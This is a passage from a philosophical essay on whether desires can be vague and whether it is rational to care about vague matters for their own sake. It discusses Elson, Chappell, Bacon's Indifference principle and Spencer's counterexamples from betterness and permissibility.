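| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The tenth turn is worth taking because it adds 5 units of money and about 4.3 of pain. The eleventh is not, because it adds about 5.8 of pain. By setting 16, she would rather be back at 0. Elson chose the functions arbitrarily, but other functions that fit the story without sudden jumps will also give a peak. A real person's preferences are vague, so the location of her peak is vague too. The claim that every turn is worth taking is then a false sorites premise, and she should stop somewhere in the borderline region, where no setting is clearly better than another.

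This model conflicts with Nonsegmentation, since someone offered only the turn from 10 to 11 ought to refuse it. Refusing seems right if each turn hurts slightly more than the last. It is less convincing if the difference is imperceptible, and Elson concedes that he has no full account of that version. But Tenenbaum and Raffman themselves point out that some neighbouring settings must be distinguishable indirectly, by comparing each with a third. Otherwise the first and last settings would feel the same. So the version that troubles Elson most may be impossible if it requires that neighbouring settings can never be told apart, even indirectly.

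Elson's argument shows only that vague desires don't require a new theory of rationality. He accepts that people have them. He distinguishes binary desires, which an outcome either satisfies or doesn't, from "essentially comparative" ones, which are for more of something and have no threshold. The self-torturer's desires for money and less pain are comparative, but Elson counts the desires for a cairn and a restful night as binary and vague. Someone who accepts all this could still think that Darryl's desire inherits the vagueness of "permissible".

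### Chappell's test

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2016), in *Do we have Vague Projects?*, doubts that there are plausible examples of vague projects. When someone describes an aim with a vague word, he asks whether that word gives the most basic description of what the person wants. He thinks it is usually a convenient label for a graded desire about whatever the word roughly picks out.

On this account, a person writing a book wants it to be better and wants to spend less time on it, and she trades one against the other. The trade may be inexact if the two goods are hard to compare, but Chappell distinguishes this from vagueness in either good. A cynic may want the book to be just good enough to earn a promotion, but then he wants the promotion. Nobody sane has a basic desire that the English word "bald" not apply to them. People who worry about their hair want others not to think less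 of them. The person who wants a restful night wants more rest, and the shepherd wants something that will guide him in the hills. Getting in shape, an example from *Rational Powers and Inaction*, a commentary on Tenenbaum's later work, seems to fit the same pattern, since most people who exercise would like to be fitter and don't particularly care whether "in shape" applies to them.

Chappell had argued a few days earlier, in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), that the same is true of pain. Suppose a life stops being clearly "relatively pain-free" at 20 points of pain and clearly fails to be so at 25. A person who cared only about that description would rather go from 0 points to 19 than from 19 to 25, although the first change adds more than three times as much pain. It is very hard to believe that anyone cares about pain this way. Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that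 the self-torturer cares about the amount of pain as well as the description. But then they would have to explain why crossing the boundary makes things worse for her, beyond the added pain.

He also gives an averaging argument against Nonsegmentation. Let *u*(*n*) be the value of stopping after *n* turns. The value of 100 turns, *u*(100) − *u*(0), is the sum of the values of the individual turns. If the sum is negative, at least one turn must have a negative value, and if each turn is worth no more than the one before, the hundredth turn must be one of them. The argument is sound if every setting has a single value. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's preferences fit a utility function, so it won't persuade them. The comparison between 19 and 25 points is stronger because it doesn't need that assumption.

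Elson's distinction suggests that we can tell which kind of desire someone has by looking at what she does once the threshold is out of reach. A shepherd who has waited too long to build a cairn should go back to his television, because half a cairn is worth nothing to him. A self-torturer who has gone too far should not keep going. Suppose someone is still awake at four in the morning, when a restful night is no longer possible. If she wanted only that the night be restful, she might as well stay up until dawn, but nearly everyone in her position would go to bed. So Chappell seems to be right about restful sleep, and Elson seems wrong to classify it as binary.

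Graded desires can still be vague. It may be vague whether six unbroken hours are more restful than seven broken ones. Some of Chappell's replacements also have borderline cases. He says that people either judge you badly for losing your hair or they don't, but a friend's faint amusement might be neither clearly a bad judgment nor clearly not one. In the model with one utility function for each sharpening, a graded desire could still need several functions. But it has no sudden drop at a threshold. Each lost minute of sleep matters a little, so it is no longer tempting to think that one more minute makes no difference, the assumption that generates the sorites.

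Chappell allows one possible exception. A child about to take her first flight might want to be inside a cloud. She cares about being inside one of the big white things she has admired from the ground, not about the water droplets. It may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one. Chappell calls such desires whimsical, but his main claim is about which desires people have. If even one child has such a desire, vague desires are possible, and he can claim only that they are rare.

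Whether the child is irrational is a separate question. Chappell ends his argument about pain by adding that it would seem "positively irrational" to care more about vague categories than about the underlying spectrum, but his examples of books and baldness show only that people mostly care about something other than the vague categories. Under Andrew Bacon's principle Indifference, a rational agent has no preference between possibilities that agree on all precise facts. The child is not a counterexample to this principle, because it is a claim about rationality and she may be irrational. Conversely, someone could think that nearly all human desires are graded and see nothing wrong with the few that aren't.

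### Harm and permissibility

The graded account suits harm well. People who say they want to avoid harming others care a great deal whether they cause a bruise or a broken arm, although both are clearly harms. A driver who has already injured a pedestrian, and so can no longer avoid harming him, still wants to avoid injuring him further. This suggests that "avoid harm" is usually shorthand for a desire for less harm. Such a desire depends on how different harms compare, which any graded measure of harm would have to settle, but not on whether a pinprick counts as harm. Fairness also comes in degrees, since one division of a cake can be fairer than another when neither is perfectly fair.

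Permissibility is a harder case. Looking away for five seconds is no more permissible than looking away for ten, since both are permissible. Under Chappell's test, we look for what the word stands in for, and in the park the obvious candidate is the risk to Darryl's daughter, which grows with every second. If that is all Darryl cares about, his desire is graded and "permissible" was only a label for it. He might also want other parents not to think badly of him, as the man losing his hair does.

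Neither description fits Spencer's exhausted parent, who wants to look away for as long as she permissibly can. On a graded reading, she is trading her own rest against her child's safety. But she can decide how much her rest is worth to her and still ask whether she may give it that much weight. Schoenfield observes that people worry about whether they acted permissibly. This also counts against the graded reading, because a father with only graded desires would stop worrying once he knew the precise facts.

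The check that worked for sleep is less helpful here. Suppose Darryl has already looked away for five minutes, which is clearly too long. He will surely look back at once, even though doing so can't make the diversion permissible. This might mean he has a graded desire about permissibility, but it could be explained equally well by his love for his daughter, or by the fact that each further second is a new choice and may be another wrong.

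Darryl might also think that a longer lapse is a more serious wrong. Martin Peterson reports in *Ethics in the Gray Area* that Thomas Hurka defends such degrees of seriousness. Murder, for example, is more seriously wrong than speeding. But degrees of seriousness don't move the boundary between permissible and impermissible acts. They give Darryl a reason to care how far past the boundary he has gone, and he can still care whether he crossed it.

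### If rightness comes in degrees

Peterson's own, more radical proposal is the gradualist hypothesis that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. It combines a claim about language, that moral vocabulary includes and should include concepts such as "a bit wrong", with the moral claim that some acts fit them. For simplicity, Peterson treats "permissible" as equivalent to "right", so an act can also be somewhat permissible.

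Peterson illustrates the idea with a choice between three acts. The first gives Alice 99 units of wellbeing and Bob 1, the second gives Alice 50 and Bob 49, and the third gives both of them nothing. The first is best for total wellbeing, the third is best for equality, and the second is very close to the best on both. If total wellbeing and equality are separate moral considerations, no act is best in every respect. He suggests that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the second act might be right to degree 0.99 and the others to degree 0.5.

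If rightness works like this, Darryl could have a graded desire to act as rightly as possible. Looking away for 31 seconds might be right to degree 0.60, and looking away for 32 seconds to degree 0.59. He would weigh each small loss of rightness against the value of answering his message. Chappell's treatment of rest and pain would then extend to permissibility after all.

But the hypothesis is very controversial, and Peterson calls it "novel and untested". Most moral theories are binary. A typical consequentialist holds that an act is right if no alternative has better consequences, and that every other act is wrong. Such a theory can rank outcomes very finely and still sort acts into just two groups. Alastair Norcross holds that acts are better or worse than their alternatives but never right or wrong. His view also allows a graded moral aim, but it gives up permissibility, so the exhausted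 parent would be looking for a limit that doesn't exist.

Degrees of rightness also differ from borderline cases. Peterson notes that rightness could come in degrees without any vagueness, if there were a sharp transition from right acts to acts that are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. In that case, the hypothesis alone wouldn't explain why no second looks like the last permissible one. And even if Darryl accepts the hypothesis, his aim may not be graded. A conscientious father might want to do only what is entirely right, and would count degree 0.99 as a failure. His desire would have a threshold at the top of the scale, and would be as vague as before if "entirely right" has borderline cases.

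## The view that it is irrational to care about vague matters for their own sake

On the view that Andrew Bacon defends in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), the child who wants to be inside a cloud is irrational if she wants this for its own sake. Bacon accepts that people can believe and want things with vague content, and that someone who knows all the precise facts can reasonably remain uncertain about a vague matter. But he thinks that a rational person in this position would no longer care about the answer. Once the child knows where every droplet was in relation to the plane, she may still wonder whether she was inside the cloud, but she shouldn't mind either way.

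### Two arguments for vague propositions

Bacon's view requires vague propositions, which the orthodox view rejects. He accepts the claim, used in the usual argument for orthodoxy, that the precise facts fix all the others, but he denies that a proposition is just a set of possible worlds. On his view, the proposition that Harry is bald could be true in exactly the same worlds as some precise proposition about Harry's hair and still be a different thing to believe. Spencer gives two arguments for vague propositions, both related to arguments in Bacon's book.

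One argument is about uncertainty. Suppose you know every precise fact, including that Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs. Harry is borderline bald, so it seems reasonable to be uncertain whether he is bald. If you are uncertain about a proposition, it can't be a precise one, because you already know which of those are true. You should give every precise proposition a probability of 0 or 1, but you give the proposition that Harry is bald a probability in between.

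Bacon thinks that explanations such as "you are only unsure what the word 'bald' means" depend too much on language. Nobody can know whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full, whatever language they speak, and the same should be true of a creature that has no language.

The other argument is that what we learn can be vague. You think two complete descriptions of the precise facts are equally likely, one on which Harry has one hair and one on which he has 30,000. Then a reliable informant tells you that Harry is bald, and you learn nothing else. If you were certain that a man with one hair is bald and 50 per cent confident that a man with 30,000 is, you should now think the one-hair description twice as likely as the other. No precise proposition could have this effect, because a precise proposition is either compatible with a complete precise description or not. If it is compatible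 with both descriptions, they stay equally likely, and if it is compatible with only one, the other is eliminated, so what you learned must have been vague.

This argument assumes that a rational person responds to new information by ruling out the possibilities incompatible with it and leaving the relative likelihood of the rest unchanged. Even then, an opponent can reply that perhaps you learned only that a reliable person said certain words. This precise fact makes a nearly hairless Harry more likely, because people say "bald" more often about men with one hair. The opponent can then deny that your evidence favours one complete description over another when both include the informant's remark. This reply avoids vague propositions, but it oddly implies that you learned about the informant's words and only indirectly about Harry's head. Spencer thinks both arguments are strong, though he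 accepts that some of their premises need more scrutiny.

### Indifference

Call a complete way of settling the precise facts a precise state. If there are vague propositions, each precise state contains many possibilities that differ only on vague matters. For example, Darryl looks away for 31 seconds in two possibilities that agree on every precise fact, but the limit of permissibility is 30 seconds in one and 40 in the other. Bacon's principle Indifference is that a rational agent has no preference between such possibilities. As a condition on utility functions, it requires that

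*u*(*z*₁) = *u*(*z*₂)

whenever *z*₁ and *z*₂ belong to the same precise state.

The philosopher John MacFarlane illustrates the principle with wealth. You can rationally prefer being rich to not being rich. But suppose two outcomes are the same in all precise respects, including how much money you have, what things cost, how you compare with other people and how they treat you. It is then irrational to prefer the outcome in which you count as rich.

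The father who subtracts 10 for acting impermissibly violates Indifference, because his score for answering the 31-second message depends on where the limit is, even though the precise facts are the same in every case. A father who satisfies Indifference must give answering the same score wherever the limit is. If he subtracts 0.1 for each second of risk to his daughter, that score is 4 − 3.1 = 0.9. He would also satisfy Indifference if he subtracted 10 for any diversion longer than exactly 30 seconds, because that threshold is precise.

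Bacon holds that it is irrational to care about a vague matter for its own sake, and rational to care about any precise matter for its own sake. Together, these claims give a definition of vagueness: a proposition is vague if and only if it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. The definition doesn't mention words or borderline cases, which suits Bacon because he wants to explain vague language in terms of vague thought.

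Indifference has a counterpart for belief, which Bacon (2018) calls Rational Supervenience in the chapter *Vagueness and Uncertainty*. According to this principle, if two rational people have the same degrees of confidence in all precise propositions before they have any evidence, they have the same degrees of confidence in all propositions. Their disagreements about vague matters therefore always come down to disagreements about precise ones. Neither principle would be plausible if vagueness were merely ignorance of a hidden boundary, because the boundary's location would then be one more unknown fact, and people can disagree and care about unknown facts.

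### The pain argument

Indifference conflicts with much of what philosophers have written about the good life. They often list pleasure, love, friendship, knowledge, beauty and the absence of pain as good in themselves. All of these have borderline cases, so on Bacon's view it is irrational to care about any of them for its own sake. Spencer rejects Indifference but argues that pain fits it, even though pain looks like a decisive counterexample because few things seem more obviously worth caring about.

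He assumes that painfulness comes in exact degrees and that a sensation is a pain if its painfulness reaches some threshold. Suppose a bath is slightly too hot, and the bather's sensation is painful to degree 12, which makes it a borderline pain. If every proposition is precise, the proposition that there is pain is the proposition that something is painful to at least some particular degree, and it is reasonable to care about that. But if there are vague propositions, the proposition that there is pain is the proposition that something reaches the threshold, wherever it is. The bather's desire for there to be no pain could then be satisfied because her sensations were mild enough or because the threshold was high enough.

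Now suppose she learns all the precise facts, including that her most painful sensation has degree 12. She can no longer hope it is milder than that. It is not a pain only if the threshold is above 12, so preferring that it not be a pain is the same as preferring that the threshold be above 12. And it is bizarre to have any preference about where the threshold lies, since the sensation hurts as much either way.

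It is not bizarre to care about pain, but it is bizarre to care about it over and above how painful things are. Spencer concludes that the obvious truth about pain is only that if pain is precise, it is rational to care about it for its own sake.

Spencer thinks friendship and beauty follow the same pattern. Anyone might prefer a friendship to a passing acquaintance. But two neighbours might know every precise fact about how they treat each other and about the world around them, and one of them might still hope that the relationship counts as a friendship. In a draft of his paper, he calls this a "bizarre friendship fetish" and suggests asking the neighbour why it matters. Similarly, it makes sense to prefer a beautiful sunset to a dull one, but if two sunsets match in every precise respect, it doesn't make sense to prefer one because it counts as beautiful.

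The pain argument is persuasive, but it relies heavily on the assumption that painfulness itself is precise. It may be vague whether a dull ache that lasts all day is more painful than a brief, sharp sting. If so, the only precise facts might be about nerves and durations, and Indifference would require someone who knew all those facts not to care which sensation was more painful. That is much harder to accept than indifference about a threshold. The same worry applies to friendship, because affection and loyalty don't obviously come in exact degrees. The argument most clearly supports the narrower claim that it is odd to care about a threshold on a scale once you know exactly where on the scale you are.

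### What becomes of vague desires

If Indifference is true, a vague desire can be rational only as a means to something precise or as a by-product of caring about precise facts. In Spencer's example, you find a fossil in a back yard and reasonably care whether it is very old. Once you learn its exact age, that desire should lapse, as instrumental desires do, even if you still can't say whether that age counts as very old.

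An example with invented numbers shows how such a desire can be strong without being intrinsic. A collector thinks a fossil is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 400 million years old, and would value it at 1, 10 or 40 units respectively. She thinks that 10 million years is clearly not very old for a fossil and that 400 million clearly is, and she is 50 per cent confident that 100 million is. The table gives the fossil's expected value to her after each thing she might learn.

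| What the collector learns | Chance of 10 million years | Chance of 100 million years | Chance of 400 million years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 17 |
| It is very old | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 30 |
| It is not very old | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 |
| It is exactly 100 million years old | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The collector has good reason to hope that the fossil is very old, although being very old does not in itself add to its value for her. If she learns that it is exactly 100 million years old, it is worth 10 to her whether or not it counts as very old, so she no longer has any reason to hope that it does.

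Vague information can still affect what she should do. If the price is 20 units, she should buy the fossil after a reliable expert tells her that it is very old, but not before. So Indifference implies that rational people care about vague matters only because of what those matters indicate about precise ones, not that they can ignore vague matters. Bacon discusses the practical effects of vague beliefs and desires in another chapter, *Vagueness and Decision*.

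Vagueness therefore carries over into desires only in a limited way. It can still be borderline whether the collector gets what she wants, since it may be borderline whether her fossil is very old. But her preferences are settled on Bacon's view, because he uses standard decision theory, with one utility function and one probability function, rather than a utility function for each sharpening. He rejects ranges of probabilities for vague propositions because they would allow options that a rational agent can't compare.

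Under Indifference, Darryl may use "permissible" as a rough guide to the risks he cares about. But once he knows all the precise facts, including exactly how long he looked away and how great the risk was, it is irrational for him to keep hoping that the diversion was permissible. Spencer sees this as a reason to reject Indifference, and thinks that betterness and truth are also counterexamples.

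### Whether happiness is a side effect

MacFarlane objects that Bacon reverses the usual order of explanation. People seem to want health, love and happiness for their own sakes. A long philosophical tradition holds that someone wants a 5 per cent pay rise, or 21 grams of cake, because she thinks it will help her get vague things like these. If Indifference is true, she should care about happiness only because of its connection with precise things.

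Bacon accepts this consequence. "Happiness is not something you can directly pursue", he writes, because it is a side effect of pursuing more specific things, which are what you should care about intrinsically. MacFarlane replies that this is a point about strategy, and that happiness may still be worth wanting for its own sake even if the best way to become happy is to think about something else. His reply seems right, since many people fall asleep more easily when they stop trying to, even though they still want to sleep.

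A better defence of Bacon would extend the pain argument. Indifference doesn't prevent anyone from caring about the precise facts on which happiness depends, such as how long a good mood lasts. It only rules out preferring one of two lives that agree on all those facts on the ground that it counts as happy and the other doesn't. This would be a good answer if happiness came in exact degrees, but it may be borderline whether a calm life is happier than an exciting one, even given all the precise facts about both. A parent who knew those facts might still care which life would make her child happier, and that doesn't seem irrational.

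MacFarlane also doubts that a theory of vagueness should settle old ethical disputes about which things are worth wanting for their own sake. Indifference settles fewer of these disputes than one might expect, because it is neutral about which precise facts matter. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can restate her view in terms of exact amounts of pleasure, if such amounts exist. Someone who thinks that love matters in itself, and that no list of precise facts captures what matters about it, can't do the same. If Bacon is right, she has made a mistake about rationality as well as about ethics, and it seems fair to ask for a strong argument before accepting that.

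### How much support Indifference has

Bacon offers little direct argument for Indifference. Spencer reports that Bacon treats it as a postulate, supported by the success of the theory as a whole. The principle captures a common feeling that it doesn't matter where in a borderline region the line falls. For example, classical logic, which Bacon accepts, implies that your childhood had a last nanosecond, but it is hard to care which one it was.

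In the last part of his book, Bacon derives both Indifference and Rational Supervenience from a more basic account that uses symmetries. A symmetry is a way of rearranging propositions that preserves their logical relations, as well as the preferences and degrees of confidence of every rational agent who has no evidence yet. A proposition is precise if every symmetry leaves it in place, and vague otherwise. MacFarlane points out that this isn't an independent argument, because the definition is plausible only to someone who already thinks that rational people can't differ about vague matters alone.

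That assumption is contentious. MacFarlane imagines that Amy and Beth have the concept of baldness but start with no specific evidence about the world. After they learn every relevant precise fact about Harry's head, Amy is 82 per cent confident that he is bald and Beth is 78 per cent confident. Rational Supervenience implies that at least one of them is irrational or confused about the concept, which is hard to believe when their confidence differs so little. The example makes the symmetry account less attractive, and so weakens the support that account gives Indifference. It isn't a direct objection to Indifference, since Amy and Beth may not care whether Harry is bald.

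The principle is still useful to anyone who believes in vague propositions, because it helps explain what they are. Spencer concedes that rejecting it leaves us with no clear idea of what makes a proposition vague, and that this is a reason to doubt that vague propositions exist.

Someone could agree that it is bizarre to care about vague matters for their own sake but deny that it is irrational. On a view philosophers often associate with David Hume, no intrinsic desire is irrational, however strange. Bacon has to reject this view, but he can't do so by saying that all bizarre desires are irrational, because he thinks it is rational to care about any precise matter. In Spencer's example, it is rational on Bacon's view to care for its own sake whether a glass of water is at least 65.7 per cent full, but irrational to care for its own sake whether it is at least pretty full, even if, necessarily,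 a glass is pretty full just when it is at least 65.7 per cent full. The two desires seem equally strange, and Spencer suspects that they are either both rational or both irrational.

Bacon could say that both desires are irrational, but then he would have to give up his definition of vagueness, because it would be irrational to care about the exact percentage for its own sake even though the proposition about it is precise. He would also need another account of which desires are rational, and a plausible one might well allow a desire for friendship while excluding a desire for a glass to be 65.7 per cent full.

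## The view that permissibility and betterness are exceptions

If no intrinsic desire is irrational, as the view associated with Hume holds, then Indifference is false. Spencer wants an argument that would also persuade someone who thinks bizarre desires are irrational. He therefore grants that it would be bizarre to care whether a sensation counts as a pain once you know exactly how painful it is, and he looks for vague matters that it is not bizarre to care about even when you know the relevant precise facts. His main candidates are betterness, permissibility, Jewish dietary law and truth.

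He claims that if there are vague propositions, it is rational to care about some of them for their own sake, but he does not claim that there are any.

### Preferring whatever is better

The argument from betterness builds on the case of the woman, one of 99 happy people, who must decide whether to create a hundredth. Spencer arranges a million possible outcomes in a series. Each contains duplicates of the 99 and one additional person, who is slightly less happy than in the outcome before. He thinks that for some outcome in the middle, creating the hundredth person and not creating them are each borderline better than the other.

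That middle outcome is *x*, and the outcome with only 99 people is *y*. Each is a precise state, so it leaves vague matters open. Outcome *x* could obtain and be either better or worse than *y*, and the same goes for *y* compared with *x*.

The woman is certain that *x* will result if she creates the hundredth person and *y* if she doesn't. She wants whichever outcome is better, so she prefers each option on the supposition that it is the better one. The table gives the simplest utilities that fit these preferences.

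| Option | If creating is better | If not creating is better |
|---|---|---|
| Create the hundredth person (*x*) | 1 | 0 |
| Don't create them (*y*) | 0 | 1 |

Each row of the table describes a single precise state, so Indifference requires the two numbers in the row to be equal. Let *a* be the value of creating and *b* the value of not creating. She needs *a* > *b* to prefer creating on the supposition that creating is better, and *b* > *a* to prefer not creating on the supposition that not creating is better. No two numbers satisfy both conditions, so if her preferences are rational, Indifference is false.

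She could satisfy Indifference by caring only about precise facts. Suppose she values the hundredth person's happiness at 2 and cares about nothing else that depends on her choice. Then creating the person scores 2 and not doing so scores 0, regardless of which is better. But then she prefers creating the person even supposing that not doing so would be better, which is strange for someone who takes morality seriously.

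Someone might reply that two outcomes are never each borderline better than the other. Perhaps it is borderline whether *x* is better than *y*, but clear that *y* is not better than *x*. Spencer has a version of the argument for this case too. It seems rational to prefer *x* to *y* if *x* is better, and to be indifferent between them if it isn't. Under Indifference, this would require both *a* > *b* and *a* = *b*.

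Ruth Chang would object that if *x* is not better, the two outcomes may be on a par, and that indifference is then the wrong attitude. But the argument does not need to assume that indifference is the right attitude in that case. If Indifference is true and the woman prefers *x* on the supposition that it is better, she must also prefer *x* on the supposition that the two are on a par, and someone who believes in parity has no reason to accept that.

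### Resisting the argument from betterness

A defender of Indifference can deny that betterness is vague when both outcomes are described in full precise detail. Spencer calls this claim "consistent and bold" but not credible. He suggests imagining someone who knows every precise fact about the two outcomes. If the outcomes are near the middle of the series, it seems clear that she could reasonably have some confidence that *x* is better and some confidence that it isn't.

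*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) gives some support to this diagnosis. Spectrum arguments typically use a series of outcomes in which each seems better than the one before, but the last seems worse than the first. They differ in form from sorites arguments, but Thomas argues that at least some arise from vagueness, and that vagueness may often be the most natural explanation.

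Some philosophers explain vagueness in terms of language. They say a word has borderline cases only if people could easily have used it slightly differently and so meant something slightly different by it. It isn't obvious that "better" meets this condition. But Bacon can't use this point to defend Indifference, because he doesn't explain vagueness in terms of language.

In *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, Sud discusses a more ambitious proposal from Ryan Wasserman, on which value is part of the basic structure of reality in a way that baldness is not, so evaluative words have exact meanings and their boundaries are merely hidden. Sud objects that this leaves the symptoms of vagueness unexplained. If there is an exact line between the outcomes that are better and those that aren't, the proposal still has to explain why nobody can find it and why it is so tempting to think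 that a tiny loss of happiness never makes the difference. Chang's view doesn't remove the vagueness either, because the range of outcomes that are on a par has vague boundaries, and the version of the argument with one-way borderline betterness applies there.

The other option is to deny that it is rational to prefer whatever is better. Spencer remarks that it would be interesting if Bacon's supporters had to adopt a view like Harman's or Weatherson's. They could do so, but the resulting position is hard to accept because it goes further than saying that a good person needn't think about betterness. It implies that someone who does think about it, and who prefers the better outcome on either supposition, is irrational.

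Bacon could make this result easier to accept by offering a precise substitute for betterness. Since the precise facts fix all the others, some precise relation holds between two outcomes in exactly the cases where one is better than the other. In the population series, it might hold whenever the additional person's happiness is above 3.2 on some scale. Indifference allows the woman to prefer whichever outcome stands in that relation to the other. But she already knows whether the person's happiness would be above 3.2, and she is still uncertain which outcome is better. Spencer's point is that betterness itself seemed to settle what to prefer, not a precise relation that happens to coincide with it.

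Bacon could also try to explain why deferring to betterness seems so reasonable. When you learn that one outcome is better, you usually learn something about the precise facts, as the collector did when she learned that a fossil was very old. The woman already knows the precise facts, so when she supposes that creating is better, she is only supposing something about where a threshold lies. Perhaps her preference is a habit that makes sense in ordinary cases but not here. That might explain part of its appeal. But the collector loses interest in whether the fossil is very old as soon as she learns its exact age. The woman knows exactly how happy the hundredth person would be, yet she still has to decide whether to create them, and the obvious thing for her to ask is still which outcome is better.

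### Darryl's hope

The argument about permissibility is simpler because it concerns one act and how a person feels about it afterwards. In a draft of his paper, Spencer describes Darryl looking at his phone in the park and suddenly remembering that he alone is supposed to be watching his daughter. Suppose Darryl has looked away for 31 seconds and then learns every precise fact about the diversion and its circumstances. He is still reasonably uncertain whether he acted permissibly, and if he prefers that he did, his preferences violate Indifference.

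Spencer asks how a preference like this would show up in someone's life. It would be bizarre for the bather who prefers that her borderline sensation not be a pain to worry that it is one and hope that it isn't, since she knows exactly how much it hurts. Darryl would worry that he had acted impermissibly and hope that he hadn't, which is what we expect of decent people. If he didn't care, Spencer says, "we worry about him and his decency".

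The last step of the pain argument was to redescribe the bather's preference as one about where the threshold for pain lies. Darryl's preference can be redescribed in the same way: he prefers that the threshold for permissible diversions be at least 31 seconds. Spencer admits that this looks strange from a purely formal point of view, but it is an ordinary thing for a parent to want. So a preference isn't bizarre just because it is about a threshold, and someone who wants to extend the pain argument to permissibility must explain what is wrong with Darryl's.

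Spencer gives other examples where the concern seems even harder to dismiss. In one, you have touched someone, and it is borderline whether they consented. In another, you have stopped someone from using a life-saving device, and it is borderline whether you had the right to. Even after learning how many centimetres apart you were standing, or which words each of you used, you could rationally go on caring whether there was consent.

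Consent also shows how far the exceptions could spread. If Harry, who is borderline bald, touches someone who consents only to being touched by bald people, he may reasonably hope that he had their consent, even if he knows exactly how many hairs he has. In this case, that amounts to hoping that he is bald. Harry doesn't care about baldness for its own sake, but he still violates Indifference, because he prefers some possibilities to others that are the same in every precise respect. If permissibility is an exception, a rational person could, in the right circumstances, have a preference about the threshold of almost any vague word.

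### Whether rationality requires amoralism

Motivational internalists hold that a fully rational person cannot be indifferent to whether an act is permissible, so rationality forbids amoralism. Spencer points out that Indifference implies nearly the opposite. If permissibility is vague, a fully rational person must sometimes be indifferent to it, so rationality requires a degree of amoralism.

Non-internalists can find this disturbing too. Spencer shows this with an example, which he credits to Andrew Huddleston, about tref, food that Jewish dietary law forbids. If there are vague propositions, whether something is tref is a vague matter. Someone who keeps kosher might eat food that is borderline tref and know every precise fact about it. It wouldn't be bizarre for her to hope that it was kosher.

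Nobody thinks that rationality requires people to care about tref. But someone who is ever indifferent to it is, to that extent, an outsider to the practice of keeping kosher. Indifference therefore implies that nobody can be both fully rational and a full participant in the practice. It likewise implies that a fully rational person would have to be something of a moral outsider. Spencer also reports a worry from Kieran Setiya. Some philosophers think that you can't have the concept of permissibility if you are ever indifferent to whether something is permissible. If they are right, Indifference makes it irrational to have the concept.

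The example of tref has a weakness that the example of permissibility lacks. If a religious authority's ruling settles whether a doubtful food is tref, a participant can ask for a ruling and stop worrying. No official can settle by a ruling whether Darryl acted permissibly.

"Amoralism" is a strong word for what Indifference requires. A father who satisfies the principle can love his daughter, regret every second he wasn't watching her and refuse to look away for five minutes. The principle requires him to be indifferent only between possibilities that agree on every precise fact, and he will never have to choose between two of those, since any two things he could do would differ in some precise respect. The more serious consequence is that he would never want to act permissibly for its own sake, even when it is clear what is permissible. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether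 a good person wants to do what is right as such, which is disputed.

### Whether Darryl is worried about something else

A natural reply is that Darryl cares about something closely connected with permissibility rather than permissibility itself. He may worry about how negligent he was, whether others will blame him, or whether he ought to feel guilty.

Spencer replies to the suggestion about negligence by considering whether degrees of negligence are precise. If they are, then Darryl already knows how negligent he was, and how self-indulgent. But he is still uncertain whether he did something he ought not to have done, and a decent person would still care about that. If degrees of negligence are not precise, then someone who cares about them for their own sake cares about a vague matter, which is still a problem for Indifference.

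The suggestions about blame and guilt face the same difficulty. Darryl may know that nobody will ever find out what he did, and even how guilty he will feel that evening. If those were his only concerns, he should stop worrying. If he is asking whether he *deserves* blame, or whether guilt would be appropriate, that is presumably about as vague as whether he acted permissibly. So any replacement for permissibility seems to be either precise enough for Darryl to know already, in which case it doesn't explain his worry, or vague, in which case it doesn't help Bacon.

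Spencer's draft suggests strengthening the argument by replacing impermissibility with mistreatment. Wherever we draw the line, Darryl mistreated his daughter if and only if he looked away for impermissibly long. A reader who thinks a loving father shouldn't worry about an abstract property like permissibility can hardly object to his hoping that he didn't mistreat his child. But according to Indifference, this hope is also irrational once he knows all the precise facts.

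The appeal to decency is less secure. We may think badly of a father who doesn't care whether he acted permissibly because, in real life, such fathers usually don't care enough about their children. Suppose it is clear that Darryl loves his daughter, is sorry about all 31 seconds and has deleted the game from his phone. He just has no view about whether his borderline conduct was permissible, and no preference either way. It is much less clear that anything is wrong with him. But Spencer doesn't need to show that there is. Indifference implies that it is irrational for Darryl to care, so it is false if caring is even one of the rational options. A defender of Indifference would have to show that the ordinary worried parent is making a mistake, which is much harder than showing that a calm one isn't.

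### Sud's partial explanation

Spencer's moral cases have received very little discussion in print, and no full-length reply seems to have appeared. In early 2025, the PhilArchive record of Spencer's paper listed one work citing it, Kyle Blumberg and Ben Holguín's *Fictional Reality*. Sud, who responds most directly, thinks the cases raise a real puzzle about why it is usually irrational to care about vague matters for their own sake, but apparently not when they are moral.

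Sud's partial answer is that the concept of what one ought to do may be tied directly to action, so that a person can move from "I ought to help" to a decision to help without also needing a desire to do what she ought. People moved by such judgments can appear to have that desire when they don't. If so, some apparent counterexamples to Indifference disappear, because the principle applies to preferences and these cases don't involve a preference for doing what one ought. Sud accepts that this won't convince philosophers who think moral judgments have no such direct link to motivation.

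This account works best before someone acts, but Darryl's diversion is over, and he has no decision to make about it. He hopes that it was permissible, and hoping for something is hard to understand without some preference for it. Sud describes the puzzle with a similar example. Regina has promised to go to a party and meets a stranger who needs her help. The need is neither clearly serious enough to justify breaking the promise nor clearly too slight. Regina goes to the party, and afterwards she may reasonably want to have acted permissibly.

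Sud mainly discusses a different contrast, between the questions people keep asking and the ones they drop. Once you accept that Harry is borderline bald, it seems confused to go on wondering whether he is bald. But Regina can go on wondering whether she should have helped, even if she is sure she will never find out. Sud's explanation is that you can ask how many hairs Harry has instead and lose nothing you wanted to know, whereas no precise question can replace "What ought I to do?", because the point of asking it is to decide. Sud also suggests, following Allan Gibbard, that to judge an act morally required is roughly to judge that one ought to feel guilty for not doing it. On that account, Darryl still has to settle how to feel about what he did.

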